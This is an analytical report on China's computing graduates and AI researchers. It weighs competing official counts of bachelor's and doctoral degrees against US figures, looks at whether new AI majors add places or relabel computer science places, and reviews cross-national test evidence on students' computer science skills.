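# China's computer science graduates and AI researchers: numbers, skills and research quality

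## From university place to research lab: the background

China awards more degrees in computing and engineering than the United States does. Politicians and commentators often predict from this that China will in time do the best research in artificial intelligence (AI). The people whose work advances the field are a much smaller group than the graduates of a whole national education system. To join that group, a student takes an entrance exam, chooses a subject, studies for up to ten years and decides where to work. China's government shapes nearly all of these steps.

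### One student's path

A student who left school in June 2026 and wants to do AI research sat the *zhongkao* at about fifteen. This local exam sorts pupils into academic and vocational high schools, and she went to an academic one. In 2019 the academic schools had 24.1 million pupils and the vocational ones 15.8 million, according to *Education in China and the United States* (Peterson, Goode and Gehlhaus, 2021), a guide to the two systems from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

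Students next take the *gaokao*, the national college entrance exam, which covers six or seven subjects over two or three days in early June. Universities admit students on that score alone, without considering essays or hobbies, the Stanford economist Hongbin Li explained in *Hongbin Li* (Peng, 2025). Some 12.9 million people registered for the 2026 exam, down from 13.35 million the year before. Most candidates get a place somewhere, so they compete over which institution they enter and at which level. Caixin's *Charts of the Day* (2026) put the 2025 intake of universities and colleges at 10.7 million, equal to about 80% of that year's candidates.

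Chinese undergraduate education has two levels, and much confusion about graduate numbers comes from mixing them. A bachelor's course (*benke*) usually takes four years and ends in a degree. A short-cycle course (*zhuanke*) usually takes three years at a vocational college and ends in a diploma. Official totals of "college graduates" include both. The short-cycle sector is large: Peterson and colleagues counted 1,423 vocational colleges and 1,265 institutions that grant bachelor's degrees. Most short-cycle graduates go straight to work, though some take a two- or three-year "top-up" course that leads to a bachelor's degree.

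Students usually have to name their major when they apply for a bachelor's course. John Hopcroft, an American computer scientist and Turing Award winner who has taught in Shanghai for years, thinks this is too early. He told Zhao and Hu (2020), in *John Hopcroft's views on China's education*, that universities should let students choose a subject after a year or two, and that some had begun to do so in certain colleges.

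For a master's degree, she must take another national exam, unless her university is one that may recommend its best undergraduates for exemption. Competition is heavy, with 3.43 million people signed up for the December 2025 exam (Zou, 2025, *Millions sign up for China's 2026 postgraduate entrance exam*). A master's takes two or three years, and a doctorate usually takes three or more after that. If she completes both, she will start her first research post in the mid-2030s. This delay matters when the latest graduate figures are used to measure present research strength, because people with new doctorates today entered university around ten years ago, when the intake was different.

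Many Chinese students take a first degree at home and a doctorate abroad, and some later return. Public data on researchers rarely include nationality, so most studies of AI talent use the country of the first degree instead. Here, a "Chinese-origin researcher" is someone whose first degree is from a university in China. This definition excludes people from China who took their first degree abroad and includes foreigners who took theirs in China.

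### What the state decides

An American university can let a department grow as more students choose it. Hopcroft said that each department at Cornell decides its own size, and that a tenth of all students were in computer science. In China, the central government sets admission quotas for each university and divides them unevenly among the provinces. According to Li, Beijing and Shanghai get more places because of their political weight, and minority regions such as Xinjiang and Tibet also get more. Two classmates at the same university may therefore have met quite different admission standards.

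The government also controls which subjects exist. The Chinese Ministry of Education's catalogue of undergraduate majors, *普通高等学校本科专业目录* (2025), fixes the name and code of every major. Universities use these codes for admissions and degrees, and education statistics follow them. A K in the code means that the state controls which universities may teach the major, either for national security or because the trade is special. In computing, information security, cyberspace security, secrecy technology and cryptography have a K, but AI does not.

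Since 2024 the ministry has revised the catalogue every year. The 2026 edition has 883 majors, 38 of them new, including "embodied intelligence" (AI for robots and other physical machines), which the ministry authorised nine universities to teach (Zou, *38 new majors added in cutting-edge fields*, 2026). Chen's commentary on the reforms, *大学专业调整不是简单的“加减法”* (2026), reports that universities opened 10,200 undergraduate programmes and closed or suspended 12,200 between 2021 and 2025. Since 2025, a fast-track procedure has let universities create a new major and enrol students in it within the same year, according to Times Higher Education's *China aims for ‘agile’ education with fast-track degree approvals* (2025).

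AI became a separate undergraduate major under this system in 2018. Before that, some universities taught it as a specialism within computer science. In March 2019, the ministry approved the first 35 universities to offer the major (Peterson, Goode and Gehlhaus, *AI Education in China and the United States*, 2021). The first students entered that autumn, according to China Daily's *AI major approved for 35 Chinese universities* (2019), so the first full class graduated in 2023. Hundreds more universities have since added the major.

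The new label makes counting harder. *普通高等学校本科专业目录* (2023), an earlier edition of the catalogue, already lists AI under electronic information, next to communications engineering, rather than under computing. In the 2025 edition, the computing group has 19 majors, including software engineering and film production. Counting "computing" graduates by official group therefore includes film production students and leaves out AI students. Hopcroft suspected a further problem. He said the government did not allow computer science departments to expand as fast as demand, so universities founded departments of AI or system science that were really computer science under another name. He was not sure how the quotas worked, but his interviewers, one of them the head of computer science at Peking University, confirmed that the government sets them. If he is right, part of any rise in AI students comes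 from relabelling computer science students.

### The elite universities

Li pointed out that the Chinese government ranks the country's universities and funds them accordingly. Peking University and Tsinghua University, both in Beijing, rank highest. They belong to the C9 League, a group of nine universities that the government singled out in 2009 and that Western writers often compare with the Ivy League.

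Successive state funding programmes have defined larger groups of universities that include the C9. Project 211 and Project 985 date from the 1990s, and Project 985 supported 39 universities. In 2017 the state replaced both with the Double First-Class initiative, which aims to develop "world-class" universities and "first-class" disciplines. It chose 42 institutions as world-class universities. The full list also includes universities that the state supports only for particular disciplines, and it has had 147 members since a 2022 update, according to *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Peterson, 2023). Another group, which overlaps with these lists, is the Seven Sons of National Defence, universities that answer to the industry ministry and whose main task is research for the armed forces. The Harbin Institute of Technology belongs to both the Seven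 Sons and the C9.

"Elite" can therefore mean nine universities, or 39, or 147, and a finding about elite students may depend on which list the researchers used. The smallest list is very selective, while the longest takes in far more students and is about to take in more. CCTV News's *多所本科高校宣布扩招 AI智能类成新增专业风口* (2026) put the planned expansion at over 100,000 extra undergraduate places at Double First-Class universities between 2026 and 2030. (Several top universities also run small special classes for gifted students, which are more selective again.)

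### Conferences as a register of researchers

No government keeps a list of AI researchers. The nearest substitute is the programmes of three annual meetings: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Journals are the prestigious place to publish in most sciences, but machine learning moves too fast for them. Its researchers send their best work to conferences, where a decision takes months instead of a year or more.

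The procedure is much like a journal's. Authors submit a full paper without their names on it. Several other researchers read, score and discuss it, and a more senior researcher recommends acceptance or rejection. The three conferences usually accept a quarter to a third of submissions. They post the accepted papers online, free to read, with each author's name and employer or university.

Conference author lists can be used to trace where AI researchers come from. A researcher can take the full list, or a random sample of it, look up each person's CV, and note where they took their first degree, where they did their doctorate and where they work now. Most studies of AI talent use some version of this method, and they treat anyone with an accepted paper as a "leading researcher".

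The definition is usable but crude. A student who ran some of the experiments counts as much as the professor who had the idea. Engineers who keep a training run going on thousands of chips may never write a paper, and a company that stops publishing drops off the lists however good its staff are. Specialists in computer vision or language processing also have large conferences of their own. The lists therefore show the make-up of the field that publishes openly better than they rank the people in it.

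### Who employs AI researchers in China

A new computer science PhD graduate in China can choose among four main kinds of lab. The oldest kind is the university group, in which a professor and some doctoral students publish a stream of papers. Since about 2017, many universities have gathered these groups into AI institutes and colleges. Peterson counted more than 50 such institutes and colleges in 2023. State-backed institutes are outside the ordinary university system. They include the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has done AI research for decades, and the newer Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

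Large technology firms such as Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent do research alongside their businesses in shopping, search, video or phones. Start-ups have no older business to protect. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund in 2023, and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was founded in Beijing the same year. Both train large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and have released models for anyone to download.

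These groups of employers overlap. Tencent's cloud business and the speech-recognition company iFlytek have each set up AI institutes with universities. In a January 2020 plan, the government encouraged "double employment", in which a company's researchers also do research at a university, and asked companies to help train graduate students. When a paper lists both a university and a company as affiliations, it can be hard to tell whose lab did the work. Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing with close ties to Chinese universities, fits none of the four groups.

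### The argument in five premises

People who infer China's future in AI from its graduates seldom write out the steps. In her testimony Peterson called AI talent "the core driver of China's AI progress", which is a claim about the last step only, and she spent much of her time on the quality of the training. Written out in full, the inference from degrees to leadership needs five premises:

1. China produces more computing graduates than the United States.
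2. Those graduates are about as skilled as American ones.
3. More graduates yield more leading researchers.
4. Those researchers work in China.
5. Their numbers make China's AI labs strong.

Each can fail while the others hold. A lead in graduates may shrink once short-cycle diplomas are excluded. Graduates with the same degree title may have learned very different amounts; Peterson and colleagues worried that universities rushing to open AI programmes would throw together "shoddy" curricula. Hopcroft's impression was that first-year students in Shanghai were better than those at the top American universities, but that four years later the Americans were well ahead. That is one teacher's judgement of a few selective institutions, but it distinguishes the ability of the students a country admits from the skill of its graduates.

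The step from graduates to leading researchers is the least obvious of the five. Research talent may depend on a small number of very good students and supervisors, in which case another 100,000 ordinary degrees would add almost nothing to it. Suppose, for illustration, that country A has 300,000 graduates a year and country B has 100,000. If one in 3,000 of A's graduates and one in 1,000 of B's become leading researchers, each country trains 100 of them, despite A's threefold lead in graduates. It also matters a great deal where researchers end up working. If half of A's 100 move to B, A is left with 50 and B has 150, without any change in either country's education system.

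A lab's head count is a poor guide to how well it uses its people. Two labs with equally good staff may differ in their access to advanced chips, in how much freedom they give researchers, or in whether anyone there has trained a very large model before. Small teams can also achieve a lot in this field.

If one of the premises is false, the argument from graduate numbers fails, but its conclusion may still be true for another reason. China, with 1.4 billion people, could have mediocre graduates on average, lose many of its best researchers to foreign employers, and still keep enough of them to staff a few excellent labs.

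## How many computer science graduates China produces

Every published count supports the claim that China produces more computing graduates than the United States, but the counts differ on the size of the lead. Bachelor's degrees in science and engineering (S&E) are the usual stand-in for computing degrees, and estimates of China's lead in them range from about two to one to nearly six to one. For doctorates, the estimates range from 18% more than the United States to twice as many. Most of this variation comes from differences in definition. An official annual total of computer science degrees awarded in China would remove much of it, but none is readily available.

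### What the Chinese statistics count

China's education ministry publishes bachelor's degree totals only by broad discipline, so it counts computing under engineering, along with bridge building and mining. The data for a separate count exist, because universities enrol every student under a coded major. In the United States, NCES, the federal office for education statistics, publishes a yearly series of computing degrees that goes back to 1964–65, when American universities awarded 87 bachelor's degrees in the field.

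The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, published in January 2025, compared the supply of AI workers in the United States and China. Its economists could sort American degrees into 2,320 subjects, but for Chinese degrees they had only categories as broad as "science".

Even the engineering total leaves out some computing graduates, because Chinese universities can award computer science degrees in either science or engineering. Beijing Normal University moved its degree to engineering in the 2024 round of approvals, according to the Ministry of Education's official list of decisions, *2024年度普通高等学校本科专业备案和审批结果*. The same list places a new major in AI education under education, "big data management and application" under management, and "intelligent imaging art" under art. The amount of programming these students learn will vary widely.

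The ministry's figures for short-cycle (*zhuanke*) colleges are more detailed, with a separate group for electronics and information. Outsiders can therefore learn more about China's computing technicians than about the bachelor's graduates who go on to become most of its researchers.

The numbers reported in newspapers are much larger and less specific. China's education ministry expected 12.22 million college graduates in 2025 and 12.7 million in 2026, but those totals cover every subject and level, including short-cycle diplomas. Counting only degrees can give a much smaller total. In 2008, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Number of Students in Undergraduate or Specialized Courses*, 5.12 million students graduated, 2.86 million from short-cycle courses and 2.26 million from bachelor's courses. Universities conferred only 2.08 million degrees that year, because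 China issues the graduation certificate and the degree separately and some students get only the certificate.

The totals have grown because far more young people now go to college. By 2024 the number of students in higher education equalled 60.8% of the college-age population, according to the ministry's annual bulletin, *2024 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2025). Adding up several years' totals counts some people twice, because a short-cycle graduate who takes a top-up course appears once with a diploma and again, two or three years later, with a degree.

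Another popular figure is 3.57 million, the number of Chinese graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in 2020. It comes from CSET, which used international definitions to compare many countries. It includes construction and manufacturing graduates, and covers qualifications from the equivalent of an American associate's degree, a two-year college qualification, to a doctorate. Over 40% of China's graduates that year were in STEM, compared with 20% of America's. This is good evidence that Chinese higher education leans towards technical subjects, but these figures are very weak evidence about computer scientists because a site engineer with a three-year diploma counts as much as someone with a doctorate in machine learning.

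### Bachelor's degrees: three to one, or six to one

The best-known comparison limited to computer science is in *Computer science skills across China, India, Russia, and the United States* (2019), for which Loyalka and colleagues tested students in all four countries. They put the annual number of computer science graduates at about 185,000 in China and 65,000 in the United States, a ratio of 2.8 to 1. China's population is 4.2 times America's, so the United States was then producing nearly 50% more graduates per head.

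Those numbers are old. American universities awarded about 56,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2014 and about 122,000 in 2024, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), so a figure of 65,000 dates from the mid-2010s. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Has Highest Increase in Bachelor’s Earners* shows similar growth, from 51,696 people earning such degrees in 2013–14 to 112,720 in 2022–23.

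China's output has surely grown too, but the published breakdown by discipline doesn't show by how much. Based on the American total for 2024, China would have to award about 350,000 computer science degrees a year to keep its old lead of 2.8 to 1, and about 510,000 to match the United States per head.

The Council of Economic Advisers found a much bigger lead, with China awarding nearly six times as many bachelor's degrees in science and engineering as the United States in 2022. This implies that China produced around 40% more of these graduates per head.

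The Council wanted to count degrees relevant to AI. Its staff marked 154 of the 2,320 American subjects as relevant to AI software or hardware, but they could not do the same for China. They instead used science and engineering (S&E), a coarser category that both countries report. They left out agriculture and medicine, which many definitions of STEM include and which accounted for 28% of China's STEM doctorates in 2022.

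The Council then tested the substitute by applying both classifications to American graduates. About a third of S&E graduates had studied subjects that the Council did not consider relevant to AI, such as forest engineering or palaeontology. But fewer than 5% of graduates in AI-relevant subjects fell outside S&E, in fields such as linguistics and computational biology. The Council thought this overlap was sufficient.

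Science and engineering (S&E) degrees are a sufficient proxy for the United States, but the test cannot show that they work equally well for China, where the mix of engineering subjects may be quite different. If China trains proportionally more civil engineers and fewer programmers, a six-to-one lead in S&E will overstate its lead in anything to do with AI. The Council acknowledged that it had no Chinese data to check this.

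The Council also defines "relevant to AI" broadly. Its 154 subjects include chemical engineering, welding technology and solar energy technology, on the grounds that the AI industry needs chips and data centres. Only 24 bear directly on AI software. Computing made up 36.5% of the American degrees that the Council counted as relevant, which is roughly a quarter of all American S&E degrees. A comparison of S&E totals therefore mostly compares the numbers of graduates in fields other than computing.

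The Council also left biology out of its American "science" total, which probably exaggerates China's lead. To match the Chinese disciplines, it counted computing, mathematics, the physical sciences and science technologies, but Chinese universities teach biology within the discipline of science too. Biology is one of the three most common science and engineering subjects among American bachelor's graduates, by the National Science Board's definition, so including it would lower the ratio appreciably.

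With a wider definition the ratio falls much further. ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to train more scientists, reports in *America's Innovation Future Is at Risk Without STEM Growth* that China awarded nearly 2 million first degrees in science and engineering in 2020 and the United States just under 900,000, a ratio of about 2.2 to 1. ITIF took its data from the National Science Foundation and China's education ministry, and the foundation's usual science and engineering category includes psychology and the social sciences, which are far more popular in America. People arguing about national decline can therefore cite either two to one or six to one for nearly the same year, both based on official data.

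Neither ratio is a good estimate for computer science. The 2.8 at least covers the right subject, and it probably differs from the Council's six more because the subjects differ than because the years do. On ITIF's figures, China's lead in S&E was 2.1 to 1 in 2011 and 2.2 to 1 in 2020, so it barely changed while the numbers grew in both countries. If the Council's narrower ratio was similarly stable, the old computer science figures imply that computing's share of S&E was about half as large in China as in America. Six to one in S&E would then mean about three to one in computing.

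That inference relies on mismatched sources, and a boom in Chinese computing courses since the mid-2010s could have made it wrong. Still, a ratio of around three to one fits the evidence better than six to one. At that ratio, China would have many more computer science graduates in total but somewhat fewer per head.

The Council argued that total numbers are more relevant to international competition than figures per head. This must be right for the supply of researchers, since labs recruit from the total pool of graduates. The figure per head helps to separate the effect of China's education policy from that of its population of 1.4 billion.

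### Doctorates

Most AI researchers need more than a bachelor's degree, so doctorates are a more relevant measure. The Council found that China awards about 41 S&E bachelor's degrees for every doctorate, while the United States awards between 13 and 15. China's lead therefore shrinks from nearly six to one in bachelor's degrees to about two to one in doctorates.

By the Council's count, China awarded 65% more science and engineering doctorates than the United States in 2018 and 99% more in 2022. The gap grew almost entirely because China awarded more doctorates, while the American number hardly changed. Other counts for about the same period give very different figures for China's lead.

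| What the count includes | China | United States | China's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&E with social sciences (National Science Board) | 53,000 (2022) | 45,000 (2023) | 18% |
| STEM, probably without medicine (ITIF) | 50,970 (2022) | 33,820 (2022) | 51% |
| S&E without biology on the American side (Council of Economic Advisers) | not stated | not stated | 99% (2022) |
| Engineering and computing only (National Science Board) | 30,000 (2022) | 15,000 (2023) | 100% |

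The Chinese totals in the first two rows are nearly the same, but the American total falls by about 11,000 doctorates from the first row to the second, largely because so many Americans take doctorates in psychology and the social sciences. The last row is the most useful for AI because it leaves out biology and chemistry on both sides and avoids comparing a Chinese science discipline with a narrower American category meant to match it. Two to one is the fairest short answer for doctorates in computing and related fields.

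China awards twice as many doctorates as the United States but has 4.2 times the population, so it awards fewer than half as many per person.

A separate count of computing doctorates is available only for the United States. American universities awarded 2,595 doctorates in computing in 2024, including 1,772 in computer science proper, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. That is under 6% of the 45,929 science and engineering doctorates the center counted that year. Because the American number is so small, a modest difference in how Chinese engineering doctorates divide among subjects would greatly change the ratio between the two countries. China awards about 5,200 computing doctorates a year if computing's share of engineering and computing doctorates is the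 same there as in the United States, but only about as many as the United States if the share is half as large. It isn't possible to tell from the National Science Board's figures which case is closer, because the Chinese data count computing as part of engineering.

The United States also awarded about 91,000 master's degrees in computing in 2024, up from 25,000 ten years earlier. The Council left master's degrees out of its international comparison because the data were poor. This is unfortunate, because a master's is the highest degree many engineers at AI companies hold.

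### Checking a forecast

Much of the alarm in Washington about Chinese doctorates goes back to a forecast in *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth*, a CSET paper by Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues (2021). They projected that China would award more than 77,000 STEM doctorates a year by 2025 and the United States about 40,000, counting medicine and agriculture but not the social sciences.

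Zwetsloot and colleagues based their projection for China on the number of students who start doctorates each year, which the education ministry publishes. In the recent past, about 93 people graduated for every 100 who had started a STEM doctorate six years earlier. In 2019, 83,134 students started, almost 40% more than in 2016, so the researchers projected 77,179 graduates in 2025. The American government publishes no matching figure, so for the United States they took the average growth in first-year enrolment from a survey of graduate schools, 2.85% a year, and assumed that graduations would rise at the same rate.

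The figures depend on which fields are counted. Without medicine, the forecast for 2025 was 59,000 for China and 36,000 for the United States. With the social sciences included and medicine still excluded, it was 61,000 and 50,000, and on that basis the United States was still slightly ahead in 2019. China overtook the United States in STEM in 2007, but not until 2019 or later if the social sciences are counted.

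Zwetsloot and colleagues projected that China would produce 55,396 STEM doctorates in 2022. Two later figures suggest that the full total, including medicine, was roughly 60,000 to 70,000. ITIF's total for that year was 50,970, which very likely excludes medicine, because ITIF's figure for 2000 matches the CSET paper's count without medicine. The Council of Economic Advisers found that agriculture and medicine together made up 28% of China's STEM doctorates in 2022. The range comes from combining these two figures and allowing for any plausible number of agriculture doctorates.

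China was thus probably running ahead of the forecast, likely because the forecast assumed a six-year delay. The CSET paper noted that most Chinese doctoral students finish in three to five years, which would make its estimates "somewhat conservative". Repeating the calculation with a four-year delay gives 87 graduates for every 100 new students. The resulting totals, about 65,000 graduates in 2022 and 72,000 in 2023, are in line with the later figures. By this estimate, China came close to 77,000 before 2025. The forecast for the United States was more accurate. ITIF's figure of 33,820 for 2022 is close to the paper's projection, which rises from 30,609 in 2019 to 35,622 in 2025, excluding medicine.

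The CSET paper has some evidence against the common claim that China achieved this growth by handing out doctorates at weak universities. Between 2015 and 2019, the number of new doctoral students rose by 34% at universities run by central ministries, which are on average the better ones. These universities accounted for about 65% of the national increase. In 2019, 43% of all new doctoral graduates came from the 42 world-class universities on the Double First-Class list.

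Prestige is an indirect measure of training, though, and the data covered all subjects, not just STEM. Zwetsloot and colleagues also cited studies finding that most Chinese doctoral graduates ended up in jobs with little or no research, and added that fewer than half of American ones do research. Counting doctorates therefore overstates the number of new researchers in both countries.

### Whose doctorates they are

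In the same paper, China's projected lead for 2025 is nearly two to one, or more than three to one if the American count includes only citizens and permanent residents. Foreign students are a much smaller group in China, where they made up about 7% of doctoral enrolment in 2018.

The United States depends especially heavily on foreign students in computing. Temporary visa holders earned 57.7% of US computing doctorates in 2024, and another 5.1% went to people who did not report their citizenship. Excluding those people raises the share to 61%, the figure the National Science Board uses. The share for all science and engineering doctorates was 38%.

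Removing these people from the count answers one question well, which is how many of its own citizens a country trains. In engineering and computing, where foreigners earn more than half of American doctorates, the two countries then come out about even per head. For the question of research strength the subtraction is misleading, because most of the foreign graduates stay. Of the people who earned computing doctorates at American universities in 2024–25 and whose first place of work is known, 1,368 out of 1,472 took a job in the United States and 23 took one in China, according to the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments. (The departments did not know where another 621 had gone.)

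Many of the foreign students are Chinese. About 38,000 people from China were studying for science and engineering doctorates in the United States in 2025, more than from any other country. Someone who earns a bachelor's degree in Hefei and a doctorate in Illinois is counted in both China's bachelor's total and America's doctoral total. National degree counts are therefore a poor guide to which country will benefit from the training.

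### America's numbers may be about to turn

US federal data on degrees arrive late, so American computer scientists follow the Computing Research Association's annual survey of university departments that award doctorates in computing. *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the fifty-fifth in the series, reports degrees for the academic year 2024–25 and new students for 2025–26.

Computer science degrees reached a record in the Computing Research Association's survey, which counted 32,266 bachelor's degrees, 12.8% more than the year before and 48.5% more than five years earlier. Doctorates rose by 16.1%. New enrolments fell by 12.9% for bachelor's courses (from 23,712 to 20,664 students), 10.3% for master's courses and 15.0% for doctorates.

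Degree totals lag behind enrollment by several years. The students who graduated in 2025 entered during the boom of the early 2020s, and the smaller classes that entered in 2025 will not affect bachelor's totals until about 2029. The association expects the fall in new doctoral students to show up in doctoral degree figures in the early 2030s.

The Taulbee survey is too incomplete to compare with any Chinese total. The Computing Research Association's account of its methods says it invited 226 departments and schools in 2025 and that 141 replied, eight of them in Canada. The survey excludes colleges that teach computing but award no doctorates. Its record 32,266 degrees are about a quarter of the 122,000 in US federal data for 2024. Comparing the Taulbee figure with China's 185,000 would make China's lead look twice as large as it was.

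The drop in bachelor's enrolment is also less certain than the headline figure suggests. The Computing Research Association found a 1.2% rise in new bachelor's students across all computing fields, including computer engineering and information, at the 95 departments and schools that reported them in both years. The 12.9% fall comes from a different set of fields and departments, so it is hard to tell how many students are leaving computing and how many are moving to related courses. The numbers of new master's and doctoral students fell in both samples, by 15.0% and 12.8% respectively in the wider one.

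Visas and foreign demand explain part of the fall in master's students. Between 2024 and 2025, international enrolment in US science and engineering master's courses fell by 24%, while Chinese enrolment fell by only 8%. The National Science Board attributed most of the overall drop to India. The number of Indian students on computing master's courses fell from 94,000 in 2023 to 43,000 in 2025. The United States may therefore soon award far fewer computing master's degrees, for reasons that have little to do with China.

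China plans to add 100,000 undergraduate places at Double First-Class universities, CCTV News reported. If this expansion and the American decline both continue, China's lead in computing degrees will widen around the end of this decade. However, a single year of American decline is weak evidence for a forecast, and computing enrolments tend to follow the job market.

### Are AI majors new places or new names?

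Students on China's new AI majors add to the total number of computing graduates only if their places are additional. The total rises if a university keeps its computer science classes the same size and gets a larger quota for AI, but not if it moves existing computer science places to the new major.

Southeast University in Nanjing admits computing students into a shared pool and divides them among majors in the spring term. Until then, they take common courses such as mathematical analysis and linear algebra. The plan for dividing the 2024 intake, *2024级计算机类分流方案*, covers 433 students. Cyberspace security was to take 32% of them, computer science 26%, software engineering 22%, and AI 20%, or about 87 students. The plan requires these shares to take account of social need, the development of each discipline and the available teachers.

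At this university, AI is one of four majors that a single intake of students divides into, so the AI major does not enlarge the intake. Counting its 87 students as an addition to an otherwise constant computing department would show growth of a quarter, from 346 students to 433, when there was none. Using the official computing group, which excludes AI, would leave those 87 students out and make the university appear to have cut computing by a fifth.

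One university's plan for one year cannot settle the question for the whole country, but it is consistent with Hopcroft's suspicion that universities used AI departments to get around limits on computer science. It also fits the recent national pattern, in which universities closed or suspended more undergraduate programmes than they opened. However, some AI majors must be at universities that had little computing before, and the government has been raising quotas at elite universities with AI in mind. Both processes are probably happening, but the published data do not show in what proportions.

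If 500 universities each had an AI class the size of Southeast University's, they would produce about 43,000 graduates a year, almost a quarter of the older figure of 185,000 for all of computer science.

Relabelling does not distort the broad ratios, because computer science and AI both belong to engineering, and a student who moves from one to the other still counts towards China's S&E total. The first full class of AI majors also graduated only in 2023, after the years that the Council of Economic Advisers and ITIF used for their comparisons. Relabelling distorts only counts of computing graduates, which matter most for AI research. This problem is largely absent from American statistics, because the federal classification treats AI as part of computing.

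## What computer science students can do: the test evidence

The argument from graduate numbers also assumes that Chinese and American computing graduates are about equally skilled. The best evidence comes from two projects, led by Stanford education researcher Prashant Loyalka, that gave the same tests to students in several countries. In the first, American students at the end of their degree knew much more computer science than their Chinese counterparts. In the second, Chinese students entered university with strong general skills and then barely improved. Both sets of tests are about ten years old.

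### One exam, four countries

Loyalka's team used the Major Field Test in Computer Science, a two-hour exam from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit. The test has 66 multiple-choice questions on topics such as algorithms, programming, systems and software engineering, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. College Seniors Beat Peers from China, India, Russia on CS Exam* (2019). The questions use pseudocode, a simplified notation that students can follow whichever programming language they learned.

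The researchers first chose majors in China, India and Russia whose courses resembled those of an American computer science degree. They then took a nationally representative sample of universities, randomly selected departments and classes within them, and tested every final-year student in those classes, as some of the team explained in the World Bank's *Who Trains the Best Computer Scientists?* In China they tested 678 students, at 36 universities according to My Kolkata Edugraph, an Indian education site. For the United States, they used ETS's existing scores for 6,847 students.

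Students in China and Russia took the exam in translation. The project's ETS tests went to cApStAn, the company that checks the language of the OECD's PISA tests for schools, according to *The Quality of Engineering Education in Russia and Elsewhere* (Loyalka, Kardanova and Chirikov, 2016), a set of slides on the project's methods and early results.

American computer science students scored between 0.76 and 0.88 standard deviations above students in China, India and Russia, according to the abstract of *Computer Science Skills Across China, India, Russia, and the United States*. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how spread out test scores are, and a gap of 0.8 standard deviations puts the average American student ahead of about 79% of Chinese students. Scores in China, India and Russia were too close for the test to rank the three countries.

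American students at elite universities led their counterparts in the other countries by a similar margin, about 0.85 standard deviations. Students at elite Chinese universities scored about the same as American students overall. Times Higher Education's *US computer science graduates outperform global rivals in tests* (2019) put them slightly below the overall American average. Stanford News' *Computer science college seniors in U.S. outperform peers* (2019) compared them with Americans at ordinary universities.

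Foreign students do not explain the American lead. The researchers treated as domestic the 89.1% of the American sample who said that English alone was their best language, and the lead held when they compared only those students. Language is a rough guide to nationality, but the other 11% would have to score about seven SD above their classmates to create a gap of 0.8 SD by themselves.

### How far to trust the gap

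A sample of 678 is small for a country of China's size. Students at the same university also tend to have similar scores, so the number of universities matters more than the number of students. If differences between universities accounted for 30% of the variation in Chinese scores, the margin of error on China's average would be about 0.2 SD. The true gap could then be 0.6 SD, but it would be very unlikely to be zero. The comparison between elite universities is less certain because it uses only part of the sample.

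Effort is a harder problem, because the score had little effect on the students. In the pilot for the wider project, Loyalka's team randomly gave students one of four test forms. Students whose form offered a personal report of their results scored 0.1 standard deviations (SD) higher than those whose form had no message. Telling students that the test would compare their university with others added 0.03 SD, and explaining the test's purpose added 0.01 SD. The team offered everyone a report in the later rounds.

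Chinese and American students may also differ in how hard they try without a reward. *Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 447 American and 280 Shanghai high school pupils with a 25-question maths test. Just before the test, the researchers gave some of the Americans $25 in one-dollar bills and told them they would lose a dollar for each wrong or missing answer. The Shanghai pupils got a similar offer in yuan. The money raised American scores by 0.20 to 0.23 SD and left Shanghai scores unchanged, which suggests the Shanghai pupils were already doing their best.

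If undergraduates behave like these pupils, a low-stakes exam understates the American lead. But they may not, as Loyalka told the *New York Times* that Chinese students are "exhausted by the time they reach college" (Hernández 2016, *Study Finds Chinese Students Excel in Critical Thinking. Until College*). The Americans in the ETS records had also sat the exam separately from the study, and may have had more reason to care about the result. Even so, differences in effort could explain half of the gap only if they changed scores by 0.4 SD, about twice as much as the cash raised the American pupils' scores.

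The exam's content probably favoured the Americans a little, because ETS wrote it in the United States and the researchers chose foreign majors by how closely they matched American ones. A multiple-choice exam also does not show whether a student can build a large program or think of a good research question. It is a fair test of textbook computer science, which is most of what an undergraduate degree is meant to teach.

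The 2016 slides scheduled the subject exam for the 2016–17 academic year, so the Chinese students who took it graduated in about 2017, before any university there offered AI as a separate major. Their scores are poor evidence about the class of 2026 but better evidence about today's young researchers, because a student who graduated in 2017 and went on to a doctorate would now be a few years into a research career. In *U.S. Students Have Achieved World Domination in Computer Science Skills*, Loyalka told Perry he thought the other countries could catch up "given time and resources". There seems to be no newer cross-national computer science exam that could show whether they have.

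### Strong on arrival, then no progress

The second project measured what students gained during their degrees. Loyalka's team tested more than 30,000 computer science and electrical engineering students in China, India and Russia on critical thinking, maths and physics, and ETS supplied critical thinking scores for American students. Loyalka, Liu and Chirikov (2021) summarised the results in *STEM Student Learning across Countries*.

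In the critical thinking test, students weigh evidence, build valid arguments and work out what follows from them. To make the maths and physics questions fair to students from different school systems, the team mapped what each country teaches, had a dozen experts in each country review the topics, and translated the questions back into English to check for changes in meaning.

Chinese and American first-year students had similar critical thinking scores, well above those of Indian students and somewhat above those of Russian students. Chinese students' scores hardly rose in the first two years and fell in the last two. *University Education in China*, a brief from Stanford's centre on China's economy (SCCEI), reports that American students made most of their progress in those last two years and finished far ahead.

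In maths and physics, Chinese students started with the highest scores of the three countries tested, then made no progress or got worse over two years. In the early results in the slides, first-year Chinese students led Russians in maths by 1.4 standard deviations, and third-years by 0.8. The study has no American scores in these subjects, so it cannot show whether Americans caught up in maths.

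Some of the Chinese students' initial lead came from selection. The Chinese students in the sample came from roughly the top 8% of their age group, and the Russians from the top 40%. When the researchers compared the Chinese with only the best fifth of the Russians, also about 8% of their age group, the Chinese led in maths by 0.66 SD among first-years, but the Russians led by 0.31 SD among third-years.

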